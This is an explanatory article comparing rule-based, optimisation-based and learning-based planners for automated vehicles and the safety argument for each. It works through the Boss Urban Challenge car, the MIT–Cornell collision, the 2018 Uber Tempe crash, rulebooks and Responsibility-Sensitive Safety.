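# Rule-based, optimisation-based and learning-based decision-making in autonomous vehicles, and the safety argument for each

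## How an automated vehicle decides, and three ways to build the planner

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus that can do some or all of its own driving. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to control steering, acceleration and braking. Some of these vehicles carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

The planner is the software component that decides, many times a second, what the vehicle does next, such as holding its speed, braking, changing lane or waiting. Engineers can write rules for it, state the task as an optimisation problem that a computer solves again in every cycle, or train a model on recorded driving or simulated experience. Each approach needs its own argument that the resulting vehicle is safe enough, and the arguments have different weaknesses.

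How much a safety argument has to show depends on whether a person is still responsible for the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the commonly used levels of automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 0 to 2, in the chart wording that PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026) reproduces, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. At Levels 3 to 5 the system performs the complete driving task, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for these levels. A Level 3 system may still ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system does not need that help, but it drives only within stated conditions, such as certain streets or certain weather. A supervising driver can catch the planner's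 mistakes at Level 2, but in a driverless car only other parts of the machine can do so.

### From sensors to steering

An ADS might be driving on a street with one lane in each direction. Sixty metres ahead, a delivery van is stopped in the same lane with its hazard lights on, and a car is approaching from the opposite direction.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and heading. Prediction software then estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds, such as whether a stopped van will pull away or an oncoming car will keep its speed. The planner takes the objects, the predictions and the route and returns a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. A controller converts the trajectory into steering angle, throttle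 and brake pressure. The loop then repeats with new measurements, so a vehicle that has begun to pull out can still drop back.

Planning is usually divided into stages. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes a route stage, a behaviour stage and a trajectory stage. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has much the same division under the names mission, behaviour and motion. The van does not change the route. The behaviour stage chooses whether to wait or pass, and the trajectory stage works out the swerve.

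The system must first determine whether the van is parked or queueing. Digital Trends reported that cars from Cruise, a former robotaxi company, considered the van's hazard lights, how long it had stood still and whether it was a type of vehicle that often double-parks. Mistaking a parked van for a queueing one can leave passengers sitting behind it for twenty minutes, while the opposite mistake can send the car into the oncoming lane to overtake a queue at a red light.

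### Three planners meet the van

A rule-based planner follows conditions and actions that engineers have written. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* documents one in full. The module applies fourteen conditions to decide whether to steer around an object, including whether it has stopped and for how long, how far it is from a traffic light or crossing, and how close it is to the kerb. The module classes a vehicle well over to the side as parked and a van standing squarely in the lane as ambiguous. The car will pass an ambiguous vehicle only if an engineer has switched on the setting for it.

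If the setting is on, the rest is arithmetic. The module keeps at least 0.7 m from a parked vehicle, because a door may open, and adds up to 0.3 m where the road is wide enough. The length of road needed to move sideways by a distance *l* at speed *v*, with sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) held to *j*, is

$$d = 4v\left(\frac{l}{2j}\right)^{1/3}$$

A 3 m sidestep at 8 m/s with a jerk of 1 m/s³ takes about 37 m. The indicator has to flash for up to two seconds first, which adds another 16 m, so the manoeuvre begins about 53 m before the van. Another setting determines whether the car may use the oncoming lane. With the safety check on, the car gives way and stops behind the van if there is traffic near its planned path.

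An optimisation-based planner has no entry for vans. It computes the trajectory with the lowest cost among those that satisfy stated constraints. Hu and colleagues give the standard form, which in slightly different notation, and without the limits on speed, steering and so on, reads:

$$\text{minimise}\quad J_{\text{end}}(x_T)+\sum_{t<T} J(x_t,u_t)\qquad \text{where}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)\ \text{ and }\ x_t\in\Omega_{\text{free}}\ \text{ for every } t$$

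The state *x* holds the vehicle's position, heading and speed at each time step *t* up to the last one, *T*, and *u* holds the steering and acceleration commands. The function *f* models how the vehicle moves. The set Ω<sub>free</sub> contains the states in which the vehicle touches nothing, so it excludes any state in which the vehicle touches the van. The cost *J* increases with whatever the engineers want less of, such as lost time, harsh steering and distance from the lane centre. A separate cost, *J*<sub>end</sub>, applies to the plan's final state. Waiting behind the van adds cost for lost time, while passing it adds cost for moving away from the lane centre, and the solver returns the lowest-cost plan it finds.

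Engineers therefore exercise their judgement by setting weights instead of writing conditions. Some weights are hard to set because there is no obvious way to compare a minute's delay with crossing a line. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) instead ranks traffic rules by importance, placing staying off a solid line above staying off a dashed one. In its double-parking scenario, the planner finds a way round without leaving the lane.

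A learning-based planner gets its behaviour from training. In imitation learning, developers adjust a model until its output matches what human drivers did in recorded situations. In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions in simulation, and a reward score shapes its later choices. Neither method produces an explicit rule for passing a delivery van. If the training drives include many people easing past delivery vehicles, the planner will probably do it too, perhaps more smoothly than a planner following written rules. If they don't, developers will learn how the planner handles the situation by testing it.

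*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests a similar case with UniAD, an end-to-end system, meaning one trained as a whole from sensor input to trajectory. Look kept UniAD's perception fixed in a photorealistic simulator and replaced only its planner, so any difference in the results comes from the planning. With a car standing 20 m ahead, UniAD's own planner drove on and hit it after four seconds. The replacement, which searched for a drivable path and then optimised the trajectory, went round the car on the left. Across 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the replacement in 13.

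Look tested sixteen textbook planners, and seven of them scored below UniAD's planner. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, beat all sixteen on the same scenarios, so Look's result does not show that learned planners are worse in general. The best textbook planner brought no improvement against cars that steered straight at the vehicle, because it relied on predictions that missed the turn. The simulator also does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which is the main difficulty in passing a van on a real street. Look calls all sixteen planners "rule-based", although the best one used an optimiser to produce its trajectory.

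Most working planners are hard to label because they mix approaches. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner for overtaking on a two-way road. A finite state machine, which is a set of modes with written conditions for switching between them, picks one of four manoeuvres: keep lane, follow, overtake or abort. An optimiser then computes the trajectory one second ahead, treating each other vehicle as a padded oval that the car may not enter. In *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles*, Malayjerdi, Alcan and colleagues (2022) gave the decision to abort to a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial which action brings the most reward in the long run. The network lowered the collision rate in simulation, and the group demonstrated it on a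 real shuttle. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) describes an optimiser that prepares the best trajectory for each candidate lane, and a final step that chooses a lane using both a cost function and safety rules.

The family names (rule-based, optimisation-based and learning-based) are best applied to the method that makes each decision. Palatti's car uses rules to decide whether to pass and optimisation to decide how. A system is a hybrid when components from at least two families share the driving decision. In one common arrangement, a checker tests each proposed trajectory before the vehicle follows it, and a fallback, such as a safe stop or a simpler planner, takes over if the checker rejects one. Waymo's robotaxis pair a learned driver with a separate checker, while NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz run a learned planner and a classical one side by side.

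### What to compare

Transparency is how far a person can trace a particular choice back to its reasons. If the Autoware car sits behind the van, an engineer can find the condition that kept it there. With an optimiser, the engineer can list the costs of the rival trajectories, but one weight may be 20 and another 50 only because someone tuned them that way. A learned planner has millions of parameters, none of which stands for a statement about driving. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) notes that the training objective of learned planners does not explicitly contain the traffic rules, which makes violations harder to detect and correct when conditions change.

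Generalisation means performing well in situations that the designers or the training data did not cover. Rule-based planners generalise badly because someone has to think of each case. Learning is the usual remedy, but it has less theoretical support than its reputation suggests. Hu and colleagues point out that real driving data is incomplete and uneven, and that its samples are not independent, so the standard statistical reasons for expecting a network to cope with new cases do not apply.

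A formal guarantee is a property proved mathematically to hold whenever stated assumptions hold. *G2DP* (2026) credits classical optimisation and search with "deterministic collision guarantees" and notes that pure imitation has none. It also observes that many leading learned planners now finish by passing their output through rules or an optimiser.

### Three kinds of evidence

A safety argument is the set of linked premises and evidence that a developer uses to conclude that a system is safe enough. A safety case is the document that presents this argument for review, and the United Nations regulation on automated driving requires one regardless of how the planner is designed. The evidence comes from inspecting the logic, proving a property or counting outcomes.

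Written rules are easy to inspect. Autoware's module treats any pedestrian or cyclist within 2 m of a crossing as about to cross and never steers around them, and a reviewer can ask whether 2 m is enough. It is harder for a reviewer to foresee how dozens of such rules combine on a crowded street. Autoware's developers acknowledge this, warning that the module cannot ensure collision avoidance in complex cases, and they want a stricter check of its output later in the system.

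A safety proof depends on its assumptions. If every state in the plan lies in Ω<sub>free</sub>, the car hits nothing, provided that perception has located the van correctly and the oncoming car moves as predicted. Palatti and colleagues assume that their vehicle can detect everything within 20 m, along with its speed and heading. Two cars approaching each other at 10 m/s each close that distance in one second. A tall van adds to the problem by hiding the road beyond it. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) addresses the case where a moving truck blocks the view. The simulated car first drops back to widen its view, then pulls out but stays able to return behind the truck until it has observed the lane in front. The guarantee depends on allowing for traffic that the sensors have not yet detected.

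Counting outcomes requires no knowledge of the planner at all, which makes it the natural evidence for a learned one. The trouble is quantity. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Suppose every mile carries the same small probability *F* of a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Once that chance falls to 5%, a clean record lets the developer say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *F*. Solving for the distance gives

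$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *F*) is very nearly −*F* when *F* is tiny. Read the other way round, *n* miles without a death put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the death rate.

In 2013, American traffic crashes caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of three deaths in about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The rate has hardly changed since. TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025. The estimate for the first half of 2026, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02, which would raise the required distance to about 294 million miles.

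The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same binomial reasoning raises it to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate matched the human one, and 96 people would die over that distance. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury are enough to make the case for injuries. But a developer who infers few deaths from few injuries is assuming a link between the two that the injury count does not support.

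The formula also holds only if every mile is alike. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the inference assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Miles driven on dry suburban streets are weak evidence of safety in snow. Strictly, a retrained planner is a new system, so its count restarts at zero. A developer who wants to carry the old miles over must argue separately that the update made nothing worse.

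## Boss in the 2007 Urban Challenge: driving by hand-written rules

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University and several industrial partners converted to drive itself. On 3 November 2007 it won the Urban Challenge, a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held on the streets of a disused air base in California. Eleven driverless cars shared the course with about fifty cars driven by people. Six of the eleven completed the 85 km, and Boss was the fastest, finishing in four hours and ten minutes. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes its rules in enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish.

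### How Boss chose what to do

A route planner chose the streets Boss would take. Below it, a behaviour layer identified whether the car was on a road, at an intersection or in a "zone" such as a parking lot, and each setting had its own rules. On a road, the rules set the gap to the car ahead and determined when to change lanes. At an intersection, they determined when it was Boss's turn to go. A goal selector issued the next target, which might be a point further down the lane, the far side of an intersection or a parking space. The selector issued another target when the car arrived, and started a recovery routine if the car failed to get there.

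This is a finite state machine. Palatti and colleagues' overtaking planner uses one, and Autoware's decision stage has too. According to Tier IV's *The Challenges of Making Decisions in Autonomous Driving*, state machines are easy to design and people can understand their decisions, but Autoware's planning coped poorly with uncertain perception and hidden stretches of road.

At an American four-way stop, whoever arrives first goes first. Boss could not simply remember which car came when, because its tracker sometimes lost a vehicle for a moment or split one vehicle into several. The engineers therefore tied the record to places on the map instead of to cars:

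1. Each lane entering the intersection has a stop line on the map. The software draws a small area around it, reaching 3 m back along the lane with a margin of 1 m on every side.
2. When any vehicle's front bumper enters the area, the software records the time. Boss's own bumper counts in the same way. A brief loss of tracking does not clear the record.
3. The software shifts the arrival times by about half a second, making cars to Boss's right count as earlier and cars to its left as later.
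4. It sorts the occupied areas by adjusted time. If Boss's area comes first, Boss has precedence.
5. Boss goes once the intersection is clear. If a vehicle is blocking the way out, Boss waits 15 seconds and then looks for another route.

Suppose Boss reaches its stop line at 10.0 seconds and a car on its right reaches its own at 10.3. Boss subtracts half a second from the other car's time, which gives 9.8, so it lets that car go first. This adjustment allows a computer to apply the rule "give way to the right if you arrive together". The engineers chose half a second because it worked well in practice.

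Crossing moving traffic needs a different calculation. For each lane that Boss has to cross, the software computes the gap it needs:

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{action}} + T_{\text{delay}} + T_{\text{spacing}}$$

The time gap Boss needs is the sum of the time to get across from a standstill, the longest delay in the system and a minimum spacing between vehicles. If these are 4, 0.5 and 1 seconds, Boss needs 5.5 seconds. A car 60 m away at 12 m/s will arrive in 5 seconds, so Boss waits. The software also adds a small margin to the measured speed of each approaching car, and the gap must stay open for a full second before Boss moves.

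A large part of Boss's design dealt with getting unstuck. A counter called the recovery level rose with each failed goal, and higher levels allowed riskier moves. If Boss could not get along a lane, it aimed for a point 20 m ahead, then 30 m, then 40 m, and then for a point 10 m behind it to get a different view of the obstruction. It then tried the forward points once more with small changes. If they failed again, it made a U-turn or, on a one-way road, dropped the requirement to stay near its lane. A separate routine, which the team called "wiggle", covered everything else. If the car had not moved a metre in five minutes, it drove to a random nearby point and started afresh.

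Below these rules, a lower layer took the current goal and generated candidate trajectories to points the same distance ahead but at different sideways offsets, with a gentle and a sharp version for each point. It scored the candidates on distance from obstacles, distance from the lane centre and smoothness, and the car followed the best one. Boss was therefore a hybrid, with rules choosing the manoeuvre and a score choosing the trajectory.

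### The argument for trusting it

The safety argument was that an engineer could read each behaviour, trace it to a requirement and test it. Before developing the algorithms, the team wrote down what Boss had to be able to do. The team's playbook listed more than 250 driving events, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection. Each entry described what Boss should do, how the event related to the requirements and how thoroughly the team had tested it. Testers repeated a standard set of these events to catch changes in one component that broke another, and their reports listed the requirements that still needed checking. Boss drove more than 3,000 km by itself over 16 months of development.

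Urmson and colleagues do not think this would be enough for a car on sale. They call verifying urban driving systems an unsolved problem. A team can prove a planning algorithm correct on its own, but they knew of no way to do so for a system that depends on sensing the outside world. Fixed test scenarios also encourage developers to build a car that handles little else, so the team added unscripted traffic to its tests, though it accepted that this could not guarantee correctness either.

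One of Boss's mistakes in the race shows that reading a rule may reveal little about how the car will behave. Boss correctly stopped behind a car waiting at a stop line, but stayed there after the car drove off. A bug had left an out-of-date list of moving vehicles in a quick check that ran before planning, so every new attempt failed because of a car that had already gone. The recovery routine eventually selected a U-turn, which led to a 2.7 km detour. The queueing rule was fine, so an engineer would not have found the problem by studying it.

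### The MIT–Cornell collision

Recovery rules also contributed to the best-known accident of the race. Cornell's Skynet and MIT's Talos collided at low speed, and both cars went on to finish. The two teams compared their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs what happened in each car.

Skynet was turning at a corner lined with concrete barriers. Its software had drawn the lane by joining map points with straight lines, which left little room in the bend. An error in matching sensor readings to objects then made it detect an obstacle that did not exist. Skynet braked, classified the lane as blocked and began its own escalating recovery routine, reversing one car length. It tried the turn again, found it blocked again and stopped enforcing the lane boundaries. While it waited, Talos came up from behind and began to pass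 on the left. Skynet's path cleared at almost the same moment, and it moved forward. Its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane as Skynet had drawn it.

Talos's software classed objects only as static or moving, with no separate category for vehicles, and an object had to exceed 3 m/s to count as moving. The engineers had set the threshold that high because fixed objects such as walls can appear to move when the sensor is moving. Skynet was travelling at about 1.5 m/s, so Talos treated it as a static obstacle and did not predict its path. Talos then turned right, across Skynet's front, to line up with its exit lane. As the gap between them closed, Talos's planner found no path that satisfied every constraint, so Talos braked while keeping the steering from its last workable plan, which led into Skynet.

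One cause was a bug that made the lane 3 m too wide and let Talos pull out. Most of the others were rules with sensible reasons behind them. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the cars' software weighted lane boundaries too heavily relative to keeping the cars clear of each other. They recommend ranking the constraints so that in an emergency a car will leave its lane to avoid a crash.

The collision depended on how two separately developed sets of rules interacted, which is hard to test in advance. But the weakness in Talos had already shown itself. About an hour and a half earlier it had touched another competitor, Caroline, which was also creeping forward and which Talos had also treated as static. (Urmson and colleagues count only one collision between vehicles in the race, and Fletcher and colleagues list both.)

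### Tempe, 2018

The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the software's actions from the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source for the details below.

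Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software assumed that they would stay where they were. Herzberg's class kept changing as she crossed:

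| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |

None of these predictions placed her in the car's path. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road.

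The rule for pedestrians also had a gap, because it gave them a goal only near a crossing. The software could still use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, as long as it kept classing them as a pedestrian, but it never classed Herzberg as one. Smart Cities Dive slightly overstated the gap when it reported that the car "wasn't programed to react to jaywalkers".

According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, 1.5 seconds before impact the software still treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her. It then classed her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. By 1.2 seconds before impact it had recognised an emergency, but another written rule delayed its emergency response for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. Uber used this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause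 violent braking. If, after that second, full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second. These limits imply a stopping distance of about 42 m from 44.6 mph. The car was that far from Herzberg a little over two seconds before impact, so it could still have stopped in time if it had braked at 2.5 seconds, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Braking immediately at 1.2 seconds would have been too late to avoid the collision, but would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 31 mph.

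The NTSB named the safety driver as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, and Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the number of safety drivers to one per car less than five months earlier.

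Written rules made this investigation much easier. NTSB could identify the steps that discarded Herzberg's tracking history and delayed the braking, and Uber could change both. The revised software keeps an object's history when its class changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can only make a collision less severe. Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because this is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, it is good evidence that the repair works but weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual case.

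The same rules were just as readable before the crash. Anyone at Uber who read the path prediction rules could have asked how they would handle a person crossing between junctions, or an object whose class kept changing. But readable rules only help if someone checks them, and according to Fortune the unit had neither a standalone safety division nor a formal safety plan. Tracing rules to requirements, as the Boss team did, would not have helped unless one of the requirements covered people who cross between junctions.

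### When rules conflict

Even with a complete set of rules, a car can face situations where it cannot obey all of them. If a van blocks a lane marked with a solid line, the car must either break the rule against crossing the line or stop making progress. Stopped school buses, which have caused trouble for Waymo's robotaxis, create another conflict because a driver may have to wait even when the lane ahead is open.

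Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out a way to handle such conflicts that the self-driving company nuTonomy used on its cars. Each rule is a function that gives a possible outcome a score of zero if the outcome obeys the rule and a higher score the more it breaks it. A rule about speeding might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, wherever *x* breaks a rule *r* more than *y* does, there is a more important rule *r′* that *x* breaks less:

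$$r(y)<r(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{there is some } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares outcomes on the most important rule and uses the next one only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order.

In a simplified version of the van problem, the car can wait behind the van, squeeze past inside its lane with too little clearance, or cross the solid line and leave plenty of room. Four rules matter: avoid collisions, keep enough clearance, do not stay blocked, and do not cross the line. Each option either obeys a rule or breaks it. With avoiding collisions always at the top, the order of the other three decides what the car does:

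| Order after "avoid collisions" | Opposite lane clear | Car approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, blockage, line | Crosses the line | Waits |
| Blockage, clearance, line | Crosses the line | Squeezes past |
| Blockage, line, clearance | Squeezes past | Squeezes past |
| Clearance, line, blockage | Waits | Waits |

The first order is roughly what a sensible driver follows. The second looks almost the same, but it sends the car through a tight gap whenever there is oncoming traffic. The last keeps the car behind the van until the van moves. Censi and colleagues tested the two middle orders in a scenario with a stationary vehicle, using nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed inside it when the lane rule ranked higher.

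Under a strict ranking that puts clearance above the solid line, a car is justified in crossing the line even if it is only one centimetre short of the required clearance. Engineers can soften this by giving two rules the same rank and adding their scores, but then they have to choose weights again.

Rulebooks would have helped with some of the failures in this section. In Censi and colleagues' approach, the planner looks for the least bad outcome even when no option satisfies every rule. Talos could not do this when its constraints conflicted. Censi and colleagues also suggest scoring a collision with a person by the energy it transfers to the body, which would make a car brake even when it is too late to stop. But a rulebook can only score the outcomes that the car predicts. If the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will continue along the next lane, the collision rule will not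 penalise a plan that hits them.

The order of priority can also settle ethical questions. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of a car doing 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. One is facing the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other is in the oncoming lane. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the oncoming lane, where it has more distance to slow down. If collisions that would be its fault count as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second ordering captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a provable rule for following distance. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities involving safety and liability should be set in national or global regulation after public debate, not chosen by engineers.

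The list is hard to keep up to date. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom of the order preserves every earlier preference between outcomes, but adding one higher up may not, and a rule for a newly discovered safety problem usually belongs near the top. NuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area. The company estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including those against scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

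### Rules written by language models

Writing and revising hundreds of rules by hand takes a lot of work, and language models can now do some of it. In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the job between three agents built on language models. A planner agent writes driving tactics in ordinary language, each with its conditions and priority. Under one tactic, a car that is closing quickly on the vehicle ahead should consider changing lanes, check that the next lane is safe, and slow down if it is not. A coder agent turns the tactics into a decision tree in Python, which then drives a car in a simulator called highway-env. After a crash, a third agent reads the vehicles' recorded movements, works out whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and suggests a correction.

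The language models run only before the drive. On the road only the finished tree runs, so it responds quickly, and an engineer can read it or change a line. Zeng and colleagues report that the tree drove better in simulation than both reinforcement learning and earlier methods based on language models. In one highway example, a policy trained by reinforcement learning moved into a more dangerous lane for no reason a human driver would recognise, and nobody could correct it by editing its parameters.

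This method does more to reduce the effort of writing rules than to fill in missing ones. A language model trained on text about jaywalkers may suggest cases that an engineer forgets, but the correction loop learns only from crashes in the simulator. The method also starts from clean descriptions of the scene, including the car's position and speed and the number of lanes. Uber's software had to classify Herzberg itself and got it wrong, and a tree that takes each object's class as given would inherit the same mistake.

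## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a driving rule with a proof

Boss's engineers chose their half-second adjustment because it worked in practice, but they had no proof that Boss would never hit anyone. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) published a set of driving rules with a proof. They worked at Mobileye, a company known for its driver-assistance systems, and named their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

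Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as an alternative to demonstrating safety by counting miles driven. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles.

No one can prove that a car will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop other cars from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes where it can. They take this standard from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others.

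### From five rules to a formula

The model starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the back of another car.
2. Do not move in front of another car without leaving it room to react.
3. Do not insist on your priority. A car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if it has the distance to do so.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

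To turn the first rule into mathematics, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a bad case. The front car brakes hard without warning, and the rear car is still accelerating until it reacts. The smallest safe gap between them, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* during that time and then brakes at no less than *b<sub>r</sub>*. The front car brakes at no more than *b<sub>f</sub>*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

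The sideways version assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, and requires a small distance to remain between them. For two cars meeting head-on, the safe gap is the sum of both stopping distances. Suppose an automated car pulls out around a delivery van at 10 m/s and meets an oncoming car at the same speed. If both cars accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during a half-second response time, and then the car on the wrong side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², the safe gap is about 49 m.

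A situation is dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too small. Cars travelling side by side on a motorway have no lengthwise gap, but they are in no danger while each keeps to its lane.

The action a car must then take, its "proper response", depends on which gap became unsafe last. A car that got too close to the one ahead must brake by at least *b<sub>r</sub>* once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If two cars were level and one drifted across, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. The other car must take evasive action only if the drifting car fails to correct itself and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone else. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* states that this may include crossing lane lines, which is close to what Fletcher and colleagues recommended after the MIT–Cornell collision.

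### The proof

For a single lane, the proof works by induction: the car starts out safe, and every safe stretch of driving leads to another.

1. The car begins at a standstill, and the rules let it set off only if the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there can be no collision, because the cars would have to come closer than the safe distance before they touched.
3. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car makes its proper response. In the worst case the front car is braking harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the rear car is the faster one from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula rules out a collision at both points.
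4. The episode ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car stays put until the gap is safe, so the argument can start again from a safe position.

With several cars nearby, the automated car calculates its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden traffic, and prove that no collisions occur if all road users respond properly.

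Step 3 assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car can brake harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the front car can brake at 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The rear car needs far less road to stop, so the formula returns a safe gap of zero. But if the rear car takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, it gains about 1.65 m on the front car. If it were following at one metre, it would hit the front car, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case and use whichever gap is larger. They did this work in a joint project with Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, to check RSS from outside.

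### How much rests on the parameters

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during it. The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives

$$15+0.4+124.0-56.3\approx 83\text{ m}$$

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 82.7 m and the required gap to about 42 m. The other assumptions matter too:

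| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None (rear car brakes at 4 m/s²) | 83 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 111 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 139 m |

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 s, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² and 8 m/s², which would give a gap of about 70 m. The theorem holds for each of these gaps and doesn't establish which assumptions are right.

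Overestimating the car's braking can cause a collision. Suppose engineers assume braking of 6 m/s², so the car follows at 42 m, but worn tyres limit it to 4 m/s². In the worst case it hits the car in front at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. Being too cautious reduces the number of cars the road can carry. If cars are 5 m long, a lane with 83 m gaps carries about 1,200 cars an hour at this speed, while one with 42 m gaps carries about 2,300. Other drivers will also move into an 83 m gap, and the automated car may have to drop back each time.

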